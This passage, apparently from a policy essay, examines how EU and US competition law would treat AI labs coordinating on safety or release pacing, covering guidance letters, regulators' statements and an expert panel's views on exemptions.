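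National authorities are a weaker alternative to the Commission. They can advise companies and decline to pursue a case, but the Court of Justice held in *Tele2 Polska* (C-375/09, 2011) that only the Commission can formally find that there has been no breach. An assurance from one country's authority would not stop the Commission, or a court in another country, from finding a breach.

A real exemption would require new legislation. The EU has passed such an exemption for farming, which lets producers agree on environmental standards higher than the law requires, but the treaty gives farming a special status that AI does not have. Constantin is therefore right about waivers but too pessimistic about advice.

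### The enforcers' views

The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, appears less receptive to pacing than its president. On 14 September she argued that the EU must keep its rules for large technology companies and AI even if they cause conflict with other countries, according to RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026). On 17 September, the day after von der Leyen's speech, she raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies and, judging by Law360's headline, described competition as mitigating AI risk.

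Ribera's two remarks are consistent if she wants public authorities to set the limits and labs to compete within them. That approach would leave little room for labs to agree privately on pace, but it would not rule out sharing warnings about hazards. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had similarly argued that week that competition already gives labs an incentive to build safely. The Commission does not appear to have published anything since on how it would treat safety cooperation between labs.

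The US Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, in December 2024. On 23 February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them, asking whether new guidance would be valuable and what it should contain, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The work was still under way in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that American policymakers already have the tools to remove the labs' fear of liability.

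In November the Chamber, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities needs special protection. In the answers, which it published without names as *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026), most of the experts opposed an exemption but thought that guidance would help. Their reasons differed:

- One expert thought that the major developers' incentives had already failed to keep the public safe, and preferred regulation in advance to any exemption.
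- Another accepted that fear of liability may discourage useful cooperation, but saw little reason to "clutter the law" with exceptions. A standard-setting body might be enough.
- A third warned that industries have a long history of setting anti-competitive standards in the name of safety.
- A fourth objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, since they lack the expertise and would soon face requests to weigh other social goals. This expert still wanted guidance, which is easier to withdraw than a statute.

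At least one panelist was open to an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" if labs coordinated without either an exemption or guidance. The published answers are a selection from one panel and concern American law. The objection to weighing safety against competition is weaker in Europe, because Article 101(3) requires authorities to compare a restriction's benefits with its harm, although it limits which benefits count.

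Several of the experts favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A European guidance letter serves much the same purpose, so labs could submit the same plan to both authorities.

Getting a quick answer may be the hardest part of seeking clearance, and one expert asked for "prompt (!)" replies. In March 2020 the American agencies promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days. The Commission's notice sets no deadline, and a lab with a finished model may have to decide within a week whether to release it. If labs waited to ask about a particular six-week hold, the answer could easily arrive after the hold had ended. They would do better to apply before the next hazard appears, asking for clearance of a standing procedure under which they warn one another but each sets its own release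 date.
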